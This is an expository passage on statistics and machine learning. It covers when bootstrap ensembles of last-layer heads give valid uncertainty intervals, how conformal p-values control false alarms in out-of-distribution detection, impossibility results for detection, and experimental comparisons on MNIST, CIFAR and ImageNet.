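Independence fails whenever a data set contains near-copies, such as frames from one video. Suppose the 400 dog photographs show only 40 dogs, ten times each. Resampling photographs treats all 400 as independent and gives a standard error of 0.2 kg for the average weight, when it should be 4/√40, or 0.63 kg. The nominal 95% interval then covers the true average only about 46% of the time. Resampling whole dogs, with all their photographs, fixes the problem.

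The optimum must also exist and be unique. If no training photograph contains metal, S is not positive definite, so the optimum is not unique and Freedman's theorem gives no guarantee for an input that activates the metal feature. An unpenalised logistic head on perfectly separable classes violates the existence condition because its loss has no minimum.

The bootstrap can fail even when the solution is unique, if the solution depends too abruptly on the data. A standard example is the largest of n draws from a uniform distribution. About 63% of resamples contain the largest observation, so their maxima are identical, whereas the maxima of fresh samples would almost never coincide. A widest-margin boundary similarly depends on a few extreme examples. The usual fix is to draw resamples of size m, with m much smaller than n. According to Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, this works in all known realistic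 cases of bootstrap failure, but it is less efficient where the ordinary bootstrap already works.

A penalty can lower coverage because the resampled heads vary around the penalised fit, so their spread does not include its bias. In the earlier regression on 100 pet photographs, suppose the ridge penalty is 1 and the target's prediction for an aeroplane at (0, 1) is 2 kg. The penalty halves the fitted weight on the metal feature on average, so predictions for the aeroplane centre on 1 kg, with a standard deviation of 0.5 kg. A nominal 95% interval then contains 2 kg only about 48% of the time. With 10,000 photographs, the penalty has little effect and coverage returns to about 95%.

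Tuning the penalty on the data makes the theory harder to rely on. In *Bootstrap asymptotics*, Beran gives the example of the James–Stein estimator, which shrinks a list of estimated means towards zero by an amount that depends on the data. Its bootstrap distribution converges correctly for every true list of means except all zeros, but the convergence is not uniform near zero, so the approximation can be poor there even with a large sample. Beran says that naive bootstrapping fails in the same way for other adaptively regularised estimators, including least squares with adaptive quadratic penalties. A head whose ridge penalty is chosen by cross-validation is one of these estimators.

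Finally, the theory describes the distribution over all possible resamples, but an ensemble contains only K of them. If the bell-curve approximation holds, the target is equally likely to take any of the 11 positions relative to 10 ordered heads. The full range of the 10 heads therefore covers the target 9/11 of the time, or 82%, so no interval between two heads can reach 95%. An interval of 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation estimated from 10 heads, covers the target about 92% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with 2.26, from the t-distribution, raises this to 95%. With 100 heads, the range left after dropping the two highest and two lowest covers the target 94% of the time.

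### When the features are numerous

Assuming that the number of features p stays fixed while n grows describes many real heads poorly. In *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, El Karoui and Purdom let p grow in proportion to n and tested whether the bootstrap gives a correct 95% interval for just one weight. They simulated least-squares regression with 500 examples, independent Gaussian features and Gaussian noise, and repeated each setting 1,000 times. A correct interval would miss the true weight 5% of the time.

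| Features per example (p/n) | Misses, residual bootstrap | Misses, pairs bootstrap | Width of pairs interval relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 6.0% | 5.2% | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 9.8% | 3.3% | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 18.8% | 0.0% | 1.74 |

The residual bootstrap's intervals are too narrow because its residuals are too small. The intervals shrink by a factor of √(1 − p/n), so at p/n = 0.5 they have 71% of the correct width. This implies a miss rate of about 17%, close to the observed rate. For least squares, this is easy to fix by dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) before resampling, where hᵢ measures how strongly example i pulls the fit towards itself. This correction restored correct coverage in the simulations.

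The pairs bootstrap, which the standard ensemble uses, is harder to fix. El Karoui and Purdom tried mixing the random copy counts with a constant weight of 1. At p/n = 0.5, a random share of 0.92 produced the right variance, but a share of 0.95 made it about 30% too large. Finding the right share requires detailed knowledge of the feature distribution, which also affects how badly the uncorrected method fails. When the lengths of the feature vectors varied strongly between examples, the uncorrected intervals were about 16% too wide at p/n = 0.1 and 3.6 times too wide at p/n = 0.5.

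Intervals that are too wide do not necessarily harm detection. For Gaussian features, their Theorem 3.1 implies that the average bootstrap variance in a direction v is a constant times vᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the features' covariance matrix. The correct variance has the same form with a smaller constant. On average, then, the pairs bootstrap inflates the variance at every new input by the same factor and leaves the ranking alone. (The theorem assumes strictly positive weights, so it applies to ordinary copy counts only as an approximation.)

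The guarantee also assumes that the direction was fixed before anyone looked at the data. El Karoui and Purdom cite an older theorem that, when p/n does not go to zero, the residual bootstrap gives the wrong distribution in some direction that depends on the data. Coverage for a typical new input therefore does not extend to inputs chosen after studying the training set.

### More features than examples

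Above p/n = 0.63, a large resample has fewer distinct examples than there are features, so least squares has no unique solution and the heads need a penalty. Clarté, Vandenbroucque and colleagues (2024) analysed this case for ridge and logistic regression in *Analysis of Bootstrap and Subsampling in High-dimensional Regularized Regression*. They derived exact limits for independent Gaussian features as n and p grow in proportion, and these closely matched simulations with 200 features and 10 resamples. They compared a penalty of 0.01, close to none, with a penalty of 1, which minimises the prediction error for ridge regression in their model.

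With the small penalty and fewer examples than features, both bootstraps underestimate the variance. The pairs bootstrap erred in the opposite direction in the table above. The residual bootstrap fails because the fitted head passes through almost every training outcome, which leaves hardly any residuals to resample. The better penalty reduces the error considerably, especially for the residual bootstrap, but does not remove it. Even then, the resampled variance stays below the Bayesian posterior variance, the best available measure of uncertainty about the weights when the data-generating model is known. Clarté and colleagues found a qualitatively similar pattern for logistic regression.

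In the ridge model, the pairs bootstrap estimates variance very well when there are many examples per feature. With p features and n examples, the absolute error of its variance estimate falls as (p/n)³, compared with (p/n)² for the jackknife, which leaves out one example at a time. The pairs bootstrap estimates bias less well. With ten times as many examples per feature, the true squared bias falls by a factor of 100, but the bootstrap's estimate of it falls by a factor of 10,000.

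The larger ImageNet network that Brosse and colleagues used has 4,032 features, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. That is about 0.003 features per example, lower than the lowest ratio in El Karoui and Purdom's simulations, so dimension would hardly affect the bootstrap's coverage for a least-squares head.

The ratio is less reassuring for a softmax head. In the two-class case, images that the head classifies confidently add little to the curvature of the loss. If the head gives every training image a probability of 0.999 for its correct label, 1.28 million images contribute only as much curvature as about 5,100 images with a probability of 0.5 for each class, which is barely more than the number of features. This is a rough guide, but it shows that a training set can provide much less information about a confident classifier's weights than one would expect from the number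 of images.

A probe on a language model is often in a much worse position because it has more features than training examples. A typical small one has 4,096 features and perhaps 2,000 labelled prompts. If the prompts' feature vectors are in general position, a linear head can separate any labelling of them perfectly, so it needs a penalty or early stopping. With a ridge penalty, each head's weights are a linear combination of those vectors, which span at most 2,000 directions. Every head therefore has zero weight in the other 2,096 directions, however many heads there are. If the target weights are spread evenly over all directions, as in Clarté and colleagues' model, about half of their squared length lies in directions where the ensemble has no spread.

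Collecting more labels can increase a probe's variance before reducing it. Clarté and colleagues found that, with the small penalty, the true variance has a local peak where the number of examples roughly equals the number of features. Doubling a lightly penalised probe's training set from 2,000 to 4,000 prompts moves it towards that peak.

Real features are usually correlated, so a few directions may carry most of their variation, and the effective dimension may be far below 4,096. Projecting the features onto their 50 most variable directions would give a ratio of 0.025, where bootstrap intervals can work well. But the projection would also discard features that hardly vary in training, like the metal in the pet photographs, and losing them could make unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

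### Using the same labels twice

The ImageNet head has plenty of examples, but its features come from a network already trained on the same labels. This breaks Freedman's assumption of independent pairs, because each training image's feature vector depends, through the network's weights, on its own label and those of the other training images. The label of a new image has not affected the weights.

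Suppose, as an extreme case, that a network memorises its training set so thoroughly that one feature equals the outcome for every training example. On fresh data, the feature and the outcome each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, so the best linear predictor has a weight of 0.8. But a weight of 1 fits the training set without error, so every resample gives that weight. The heads therefore agree perfectly, and the interval has zero width and zero coverage.

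Milder overfitting narrows the intervals less, because by the formula for M the heads' spread is proportional to the size of the residuals. If the network's earlier training has shrunk the training residuals to a fifth of their size on fresh data, the intervals are a fifth of the correct width. A nominal 95% interval then covers about 30% of the time, even if its centre is right. Adding heads doesn't help, because they all train on the same overfitted features.

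Resampling only the head also leaves out the variability of the features themselves. Another training run, or another sample of photographs, would have produced a different feature map. If the features and the head learn from independent samples, the variance of the prediction f̂(x) splits into two parts:

Var f̂(x) = E[Var(f̂(x) given φ)] + Var(E[f̂(x) given φ])

Bootstrap heads on one frozen feature map estimate the variance inside the first term. They give no information about the second term, which measures how much the average prediction varies across feature maps.

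Sample splitting avoids using the same labels twice by training the network on one part of the data, freezing it, and then training and resampling the heads on the other part. Given the feature map, the held-out pairs are again independent draws from one distribution, so Freedman's theorem can apply. The target becomes the best linear predictor on that feature map, and the second term is still missing.

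Splitting the data leaves less for each stage. Reserving a tenth of ImageNet for the heads gives them 128,000 images, which raises the ratio of features to examples to about 0.03 and makes the heads vary about 3.2 times as much as they would with the full number of fresh examples. Swapping the two parts and averaging the results would use all the data for both stages, but it would require two networks and a pass through each for every new input.

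A probe on a pretrained language model may not need data splitting. If the 2,000 prompts and their labels played no part in training the model, its feature map is already independent of them. The probe's main problem is then the number of features, rather than reused labels as with the ImageNet head. Choosing the probe's layer by its performance on those same 2,000 labels would weaken this independence.

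### Resampling the whole network

One way to include the missing variability is to let the whole network respond to the resampled data. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes (2022) did this in *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* without fully retraining each network. They trained five networks on the real data from different random starts and saved a copy of each after 70% of its training. They then simulated new outcomes from each finished network's predicted mean and noise, and repeated the last 30% of training on those outcomes from the saved copy. The late starting point was meant to keep each network near the same local minimum, so that its predictions would change because of the new outcomes and not a new random start. All the layers could change, unlike in an ensemble of heads on frozen features.

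Measuring coverage requires knowing the true mean, so they built artificial versions of eight standard regression data sets. For each one, a random forest fitted to the real data served as the truth, and a second forest supplied the noise level. They generated 100 training sets from these and recorded how often a nominal 80% interval contained the true mean at each test input. Their score is the average squared difference between this coverage rate and 80%, and its square root gives a typical difference in percentage points.

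On the concrete strength data set, coverage typically departed from the nominal 80% by 16 points for Sluijterman and colleagues' bootstrapped deep ensemble, 29 points for an ordinary deep ensemble, and 57 points for a naive bootstrap that trained each network on a resample of the data. Across all eight data sets, the departures ranged from 9 to 33 points for their method, 8 to 37 for the ordinary ensemble, and 29 to 79 for the naive bootstrap. The 79-point departure, on a data set about robot arm movement, means that the naive bootstrap's intervals almost never contained the true value. Those intervals were only slightly narrower on average than the ordinary ensemble's (0.12 against 0.14), so their centres must have been wrong as well. The naive bootstrap also made larger prediction errors, which Sluijterman and colleagues attribute to each network effectively having less data.

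On a power-plant data set, the coverage of the bootstrapped ensemble's 80% prediction intervals was typically off by about 3 percentage points, while the coverage of its intervals for the mean was off by about 29. As with the dogs' weights, the noise in the outcome hid the errors in the estimated mean.

A further experiment separated the sources of variance. For the concrete data, networks trained on fresh outcomes from different random starts had a total variance of 13.0. The method attributed 6.5 to random training and 6.0 to the random outcomes, for a total of 12.5. Its total was within about 4% of the correct value on three of the four data sets and 22% too high on the fourth. An ordinary deep ensemble measures only the variance from random training. Heads on a single frozen network measure none of that variance, and they include the effect of random outcomes only through the last layer.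 Sluijterman and colleagues did not test such heads, so their figures show that the omitted variance can be large but not how low the coverage of a head-only ensemble would be.

Their method has its own guarantee that the intervals have at least their nominal coverage, provided that the networks' errors follow a bell curve centred on zero and the retraining reproduces the variance due to the data. In the simulations, all the networks shared a large bias on some inputs, so the first condition failed there and coverage was low. The method needs 30% more training than a deep ensemble and twice as many passes through a network for each prediction.

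Sluijterman and colleagues advise against using confidence intervals to detect out-of-distribution inputs. The intervals can widen for other reasons, such as noisier outcomes, and the assumptions behind them are bound to fail where training data are scarce. This is a strong objection to treating an aeroplane's interval as calibrated, though aeroplanes might still get wider intervals than dogs.

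## Can conformal calibration give the detector a guarantee?

Conformal calibration can guarantee a limit on false alarms for any disagreement score, whatever the sample size. It needs a calibration set, which is a sample of familiar inputs kept out of training. The detector computes their scores once and then gives each new input a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (n + 1)

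where n is the size of the calibration set. A small p means that few familiar inputs made the heads disagree as much.

Suppose the calibration set holds 99 photographs of cats and dogs, and the detector flags an input when p is 0.05 or less. It then flags a new photograph if at most four calibration scores equal or exceed its own. If five do, p is 6/100, or 0.06, and the photograph passes. Since p can't go below 1/(n + 1), a detector with fewer than 19 calibration inputs never flags anything at this level.

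### Why the false-alarm bound holds

The proof assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and test examples would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. If the new photograph shows an ordinary cat or dog, its score is exchangeable with the 99 calibration scores. Without ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The detector flags the photograph only if its score is in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is 5/100.

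Ties can't raise this probability. A photograph counts as extreme if at most five of the 100 scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. All the extreme photographs score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one among them, so there are at most five. The new photograph is no more likely than any other to be extreme, so its probability of being extreme is at most 5%. By the same argument, a familiar input gets p ≤ α with probability at most α, for any α.

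The proof doesn't depend on what the score measures, so the false-alarm bound holds even when early stopping, too many features or reused labels make a bootstrap interval unreliable. The calibration photographs don't need labels, because the ensemble's disagreement depends only on the input.

The calibration examples have to stay out of the training of both the network and the heads. *ConfHit* (2026), a method for vetting generated designs, states the same condition for its p-values. Heads usually agree more on examples they trained on. For least-squares heads with 300 Gaussian features and 1,000 training examples, the formula σ²A⁻¹ gives a variance about 43% higher on average for fresh inputs than for training inputs. A threshold taken from the training photographs would therefore be too low and cause too many false alarms.

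The bound also fails if the familiar inputs change after calibration. Conformal prediction sets, which list the plausible labels for an input, have the same weakness. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) found that sets meant to contain the right label 80% of the time did so for only 30% of heavily altered CIFAR-10 images.

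### A score of pure noise passes

Suppose the detector's score is a random number that doesn't depend on the photograph. The proof still applies, so the detector flags 5% of dogs. It also flags 5% of aeroplanes, and its AUROC is 0.5. A score can do even worse and still satisfy the bound. If the heads agree more about every aeroplane than about any dog, each aeroplane gets a p-value of 1 and the detector flags none of them.

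Calibration can't fix such a score. A higher score never gets a higher p-value, so calibration keeps the ranking of the inputs, apart from some ties. It sets a threshold on that ranking, and the share of aeroplanes above the threshold depends entirely on the heads and the features.

The 5% is also an average over all familiar inputs. If hairless cats make up a tenth of them, the detector could flag half of the hairless cats and nothing else, and still have a false-alarm rate of exactly 5%. The rate can be even higher for an individual animal. If a hairless cat's score is at the 99th percentile of familiar scores, the detector would flag it with more than 99% of possible calibration sets of 99 photographs. Calibrating hairless cats separately would control their false-alarm rate but require at least 19 photographs of them and a way to recognise the group.

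### One calibration set, many tests

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that the bound holds on average over calibration sets, while a working detector uses one set for thousands of inputs. For continuous scores, the false-alarm rate of a particular calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where n is the number of calibration inputs and ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 99 calibration inputs and α = 0.05, the rate averages 5%, but the middle 95% of calibration sets have rates from about 1.7% to 10%. With 999 inputs the range narrows to between 3.7% and 6.4%.

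A user who wants more certainty can set a stricter threshold. If the detector flags an input only when at most one of the 99 calibration scores equals or exceeds the input's score, the false-alarm rate is at most 5% for about 96% of calibration sets. Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that this kind of assurance holds for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 calibration inputs and 90% assurance, their adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. Larger p-values make the detector miss some unfamiliar inputs it would otherwise have caught.

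Sharing a calibration set also makes the tests dependent. If the calibration photographs happen to have unusually low scores, every later photograph gets a p-value that is too small. Bates and colleagues show that the correlation between the p-values of two familiar inputs is exactly 1/(n + 2), or about 0.01 for 99 calibration photographs. That sounds negligible, but it adds up when a test combines many p-values. Fisher's method, for example, checks whether a batch contains any outliers by adding up the logarithms of its p-values, and it assumes that they are independent. If the batch is three times the size of the calibration set, the variance of the sum is about four times what the method assumes. A nominal 5% test then raises a false alarm on 20.5% of entirely familiar batches. With the unluckiest tenth of calibration sets, it does so on at least 71.7% of them. (These figures are limits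 for large calibration sets.)

Despite the dependence between conformal p-values, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of familiar inputs among those the detector flags. For m inputs, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this keeps the false discovery rate at or below α, on average over calibration sets, because conformal p-values are positively dependent.

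This guarantee is more useful than a 5% false-alarm rate to someone who has to investigate each alarm, but it can require a large calibration set. Suppose 10 of 1,000 photographs show aeroplanes and α is 0.1. To flag 10 photographs, the procedure requires their p-values to be at most 0.001, which is possible only with at least 999 calibration photographs. With only 99, no p-value can be below 0.01, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 photographs. The guarantee also doesn't ensure detection, since it holds even when the score is random noise and the procedure usually flags nothing.

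### Intervals from out-of-bag heads

Ranking can also produce intervals for outcomes. The simplest method, split conformal prediction, measures prediction errors on a calibration set and forms an interval by extending each new prediction in both directions by a high quantile of those errors. The intervals have at least 1 − α coverage, but the calibration set takes labelled examples that could have trained the heads.

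A bootstrap ensemble can avoid the split because each resample leaves out about 37% of the examples. In *Predictive Inference Is Free with the Jackknife+-after-Bootstrap*, Kim, Xu and Barber (2020) use these omissions to measure errors. Suppose an ensemble of 100 heads learns to predict the weights of dogs from 99 training photographs, and the target level is 95%:

1. For each training dog i, average the roughly 37 heads whose resamples missed it, called its out-of-bag heads, and record the size Rᵢ of their error on that dog.
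2. For a new dog with features φ(x), compute the same average again for each i, and write it μ₋ᵢ(x).
3. Take the fifth-smallest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) − Rᵢ as the lower end of the interval and the fifth-largest value of μ₋ᵢ(x) + Rᵢ as the upper end.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − 2α, which is 90% here. The proof sets up a tournament in which the 99 training dogs and the new dog all play each other. For each pair, it averages the heads that trained on neither dog, and the dog with the larger prediction error wins. If the interval misses the new dog's weight, that dog must have won at least 95 of its 99 matches. Suppose s dogs each won all but at most four of their matches. They played s(s − 1)/2 matches among themselves, and at least one dog failed to win each of these, so s(s − 1)/2 ≤ 4s and s is at most 9. By exchangeability, the new dog is one of them with probability at most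 9%.

The tournament has to treat all 100 dogs alike, but no head in the real ensemble was trained on the new dog. Kim and colleagues correct for this by drawing the number of heads from a binomial distribution. This is the distribution of how many heads would remain after fitting heads to resamples of all 100 dogs and discarding every head trained on the new one. They expect a fixed number to work about as well when the ensemble is large. The fitting method's results must also not depend on the order of the examples, at least on average over the method's own randomness.

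The 2 in 1 − 2α comes from the earlier method of *Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (2019), which refits the model without each example in turn. According to *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023), that method can't avoid the 2 without further assumptions. In practice, coverage is usually better than the worst case. Kim and colleagues tested their intervals on data about crime rates, blog comments and medical care, using ridge regression, random forests and neural networks, with only 40 training examples each time. Coverage was close to the 90% target, although the theorem guaranteed only 80%. With full-size resamples, they needed about 55 model fits on average to get 20 out-of-bag models per example. Fitting a separate ensemble of 20 models without each example would have taken 800 fits.

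The out-of-bag interval is meant to contain the individual dog's weight and has a guarantee for any sample size, whereas the plain bootstrap interval is meant to contain the mean prediction and relies on large-sample theory.

The frozen feature map can still break the guarantee. If the network trained on the same dogs, a head whose bootstrap sample left out a dog still uses features shaped by that dog's weight. In the earlier case where one feature memorises the training outcomes, even the out-of-bag errors are zero. As with the plain interval, the heads need examples that the network never trained on.

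Out-of-bag intervals are also poor detectors, because averaging the heads' predictions removes most of their disagreement. In the earlier example with 100 pet photographs and noise of 1 kg, the heads' predictions had a standard deviation of 1 kg for the aeroplane and 0.1 kg for the pet. With 100 heads, the out-of-bag averages for the aeroplane would typically vary by less than 0.2 kg. The errors Rᵢ are around 1 kg and are the same for every new input, so the aeroplane's interval would be hardly wider than the pet's. Kim and colleagues note that the method also works with weighted errors. Dividing each error by the heads' spread on that example, and multiplying by their spread on the new input, would make the intervals wider where the heads disagree more. Detection would still depend on the spread, and coverage would come from the ranking of the errors.

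### No useful coverage at every input

An interval with 95% coverage overall can still fail for a particular kind of input. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every patient under 25. A stronger guarantee would require 95% coverage at each input, whatever the distribution of the data. The paper restates an earlier result that, when no single feature vector has positive probability, any method with this guarantee gives intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. With continuous features, no training dog has exactly the same features as the new one, so the data can't rule out that dogs with exactly these features weigh far more than dogs with similar features.

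Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An interval with 99.5% coverage overall meets this requirement, because even if all its misses fell in one such group, they would make up at most 5% of it. For the 400 similar dogs in the earlier example, this means extending the interval by 11 kg to either side instead of 8. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better without assumptions about the distribution. Useful guarantees become possible if the groups come from a limited collection chosen in advance.

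*Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) notes in its survey of this work that similar impossibility results apply to intervals for the mean or median outcome at a given input. People often want the bootstrap interval to cover the mean, and in that case ranking can't simply replace the classical assumptions.

### No detector for every alternative

Guaranteeing a detection rate would require some information about unfamiliar inputs, and the calibration set contains none. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that every score fails to detect some unfamiliar distributions, even if it uses exact knowledge of the familiar one. As long as different inputs can share a score, some other distribution of inputs produces the same distribution of scores. The detector then flags those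 inputs at its false-alarm rate, which is no better than guessing.

We can construct one in the two-feature example, where the heads' variance is f₁²/100 + f₂², with f₁ the ear feature and f₂ the metal feature. Suppose we replace each familiar pet with an input that has no metal and an ear feature of √(f₁² + 100f₂²). The variance stays the same, so the detector still flags 5% of the inputs. Yet the replacements are a different population, because their metal feature is always zero and their ear feature is never negative. A person could spot this pattern in a large batch, but the detector judges one input at a time.

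Such populations may never occur in practice, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should specify which unfamiliar distributions matter. If the unfamiliar distribution is known, the best possible score is the ratio of its density to the familiar density. Even this score makes mistakes when the two distributions overlap, because some inputs could come from either. If they don't overlap, knowing the exact familiar density is enough for perfect detection, because unfamiliar inputs have zero density under it.

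A real detector has only a finite sample from the familiar distribution. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study whether that can be enough. They call detection learnable if a single training procedure approaches the best achievable error as the sample grows, at a rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration. Detection is not learnable if those pairs include overlapping ones of every kind. Even without overlap, it is not learnable for classifiers that can accept infinitely many inputs as familiar and have a finite VC dimension, a measure of flexibility that is generally finite for networks of fixed size. They also prove a similar result for AUROC.

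A finite sample leaves gaps, and the sample alone can't determine whether inputs in those gaps are familiar. Suppose each training photograph is described by a single feature with a value between 0 and 1. The familiar distribution might fill that whole range, or it might leave out a narrow interval that contains unfamiliar inputs. If no training example falls in the interval, the sample is the same in both cases, but the detector should accept an input there in the first case and flag it in the second.

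### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, ask what conditions the two distributions must meet, besides not overlapping, for OOD detection to be learnable. They also consider a weaker kind of learnability, in which the required sample size may depend on the unknown distribution.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable in the weaker sense? | Does one sample size work for every distribution? |
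|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Either distribution has a density that varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes | Yes, under the same condition |
| The familiar distribution has a density and a convex region of support | Yes | No |

If the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs has a known width, the simplest rule is to accept an input that lies within that width of some training example and flag any other input. This rule catches every unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region. But filling that region can take a very large sample. If the familiar inputs occupy a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and the gap is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least four billion examples.

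An ensemble of heads may miss unfamiliar inputs even when a clear gap separates them from familiar ones. Suppose a single feature is close to −1 for every cat, +1 for every dog and 0 for every aeroplane. The nearest-example rule with a gap of 0.5 flags every aeroplane. Now suppose the heads are least-squares models with an intercept, trained to predict weight from n animals, half cats and half dogs, with the same noise variance σ² for all. The variance of their predictions is (σ²/n)(1 + d²), where d is the distance from the average familiar input in standard deviations. This is about σ²/n for an aeroplane and 2σ²/n for a typical pet. The predictions therefore vary least for aeroplanes, and the conformal test flags none of them. With these heads, the test catches unfamiliar inputs only if the feature map places them farther from the average than almost all familiar inputs, which a gap alone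 does not ensure.

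## How well do such ensembles detect unfamiliar inputs in experiments?

Calibration can limit false alarms, but experiments are needed to show how many unfamiliar inputs score above the threshold. In the most direct test of bootstrap heads, Brosse and colleagues compared them with three other methods of producing varied heads, and with versions of all four methods that varied the whole network. One of the other methods was dropout, which switches off random features at each prediction. The other two saved copies of the head during further training, one with added noise and one without. The test images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

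### Finding mistakes on familiar images

Brosse and colleagues first tested how well each score identifies a classifier's own mistakes. They computed the error rate among the answered images at every possible answer rate, then averaged these error rates; a lower average is better. Suppose a classifier gets one of four photographs wrong. If it is least confident about that photograph, the error rates for answering one, two, three and four photographs are 0, 0, 0 and 1/4, which average 6%. If it is most confident about that photograph, they are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 52%.

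The table shows this average for a single network and for bootstrap heads scored in two ways, by the average softmax probability of the predicted class and by the standard deviation of that probability across heads. For the whole-network bootstrap, each copy of the trained network continued training on its own resample with all layers free to change, and the table gives the result for the better of these two scores.

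| Data set | Single network | Bootstrap heads, average probability | Bootstrap heads, spread | Whole-network bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.17% | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.67% | 0.66% | 0.69% | 0.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.3% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet | 13.5% | 9.8% | 11.9% | not tested |

Changing only the last layer worked better than changing the whole network on CIFAR-10 (by 8%) and CIFAR-100 (by 11%), but worse on MNIST. Brosse and colleagues suspect that many different feature maps solve an easy task like MNIST, so varying the features adds useful diversity, whereas on a harder task most changes to a good feature map make it worse.

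Resampling probably contributed little to the bootstrap ensemble's good ImageNet result. Heads saved during further training on the full data reached 10.1%, and a single network with one extra layer reached 10.3%. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of averaging heads from that of training the last layer for longer.

The spread did worse than the average probability on all four data sets. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 it even did worse than the softmax probability of a single network. This is partly because scores do better on this test if they reflect noise as well as lack of knowledge, and the spread leaves noise out. The spread should be better suited to detecting unfamiliar inputs.

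### Finding unfamiliar classes

For the out-of-distribution test, Brosse and colleagues trained each network on half the classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 and treated the other half as unfamiliar. They left out ImageNet because retraining its network would have taken too much computation. The table gives the AUROC, using whichever score did best for the last two columns.

| Data set | Single network | Bootstrap heads, average probability | Bootstrap heads, spread | Heads from noisy training | Whole-network bootstrap |
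|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.886 | 0.872 | 0.885 | 0.918 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.789 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.715 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.728 | 0.720 |

The spread of the bootstrap heads never detected unfamiliar inputs better than the softmax probability of a single network. It worked better than the heads' average probability on MNIST but worse on both CIFAR sets. Even with the better of these two bootstrap scores, the bootstrap ranked last among the four last-layer methods on every data set, although all four were within 0.004 of each other on CIFAR-10.

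These results come from one run and have no error bars. With 5,000 familiar and 5,000 unfamiliar test images, an AUROC near 0.78 has a standard error of about 0.005 from sampling alone. Comparisons on the same images are more precise, but a gain of 0.001 or 0.002 over a single network is still no evidence of an improvement. Tuning also favoured the ensembles. On the CIFAR sets, Brosse and colleagues reported the best bootstrap result from a search over seven learning rates and two ensemble sizes, while the single network had nothing to tune.

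The bootstrap may have done so poorly because nearly all its heads agreed on the class of nearly every image, familiar or not. A third score, the entropy of the heads' votes across classes, had an AUROC of 0.499 for bootstrap heads on CIFAR-100, which is chance. Such agreement would produce this result because most scores would be tied at zero. The heads shared a starting point and trained for only 10 epochs, so they had little opportunity to move apart.

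The noisy training method started from the same weights but did better, possibly because its noise pushes the weights in every direction of feature space, including those in which the training data hardly vary. Resampling alone moves the weights very little in such directions if training stops early. Random anchors might help bootstrap heads for the same reason, but Brosse and colleagues did not test them.

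Brosse and colleagues deliberately took all the unfamiliar images in this experiment from the same collection as the familiar ones, so that the two groups would be similar. The results therefore don't show how bootstrap heads would respond to plainly different images, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on animals and vehicles.

### Does resampling whole networks help?

Researchers disagree about the value of the bootstrap for whole networks, and people often cite this debate against resampling in general. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported that the bootstrap made deep ensembles worse, but they gave no figures. They added that another group had independently found the same, though that group was trying to improve accuracy rather than uncertainty estimates.

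In experiments by Brosse and colleagues on CIFAR-100, the original network had an accuracy of 70.5%, compared with 68.7% for the whole-network bootstrap and 69.6% for copies saved while the network continued training on all the data. They suspect that each resampled network ended in a worse solution because it had fewer distinct images to learn from. The two methods were almost equal at detecting unfamiliar classes on CIFAR-100 (0.720 for the bootstrap and 0.719 for the saved copies) and CIFAR-10 (0.794 and 0.791). The bootstrap was clearly behind only on MNIST, at 0.909 against 0.936. Every copy started from the same trained network, so this bootstrap was a milder form of resampling than training each network from scratch.

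Shin and colleagues accept that losing a third of the data is harmful, but they try to fix the bootstrap by giving every example a positive weight. On rotated handwritten digits, a single network from an ordinary bootstrap misclassified 22.6% of the test images, and an average of 25 such networks misclassified 18.6%. Their method, Neural Bootstrapper, misclassified 17.9% with one prediction and 14.5% with an average of 25. The method differs from the ordinary bootstrap in more than its weights, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from keeping all the examples.

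Training on resamples reduces accuracy much less for heads on frozen features than for whole networks, because the network has already learned its features from the full data. In the experiments of Brosse and colleagues, bootstrap heads were 70.4% accurate on CIFAR-100, 0.1 points below the original network, and the drop on CIFAR-10 was also 0.1 points. The heads' problem was instead that they differed too little from one another.

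### Neural Bootstrapper

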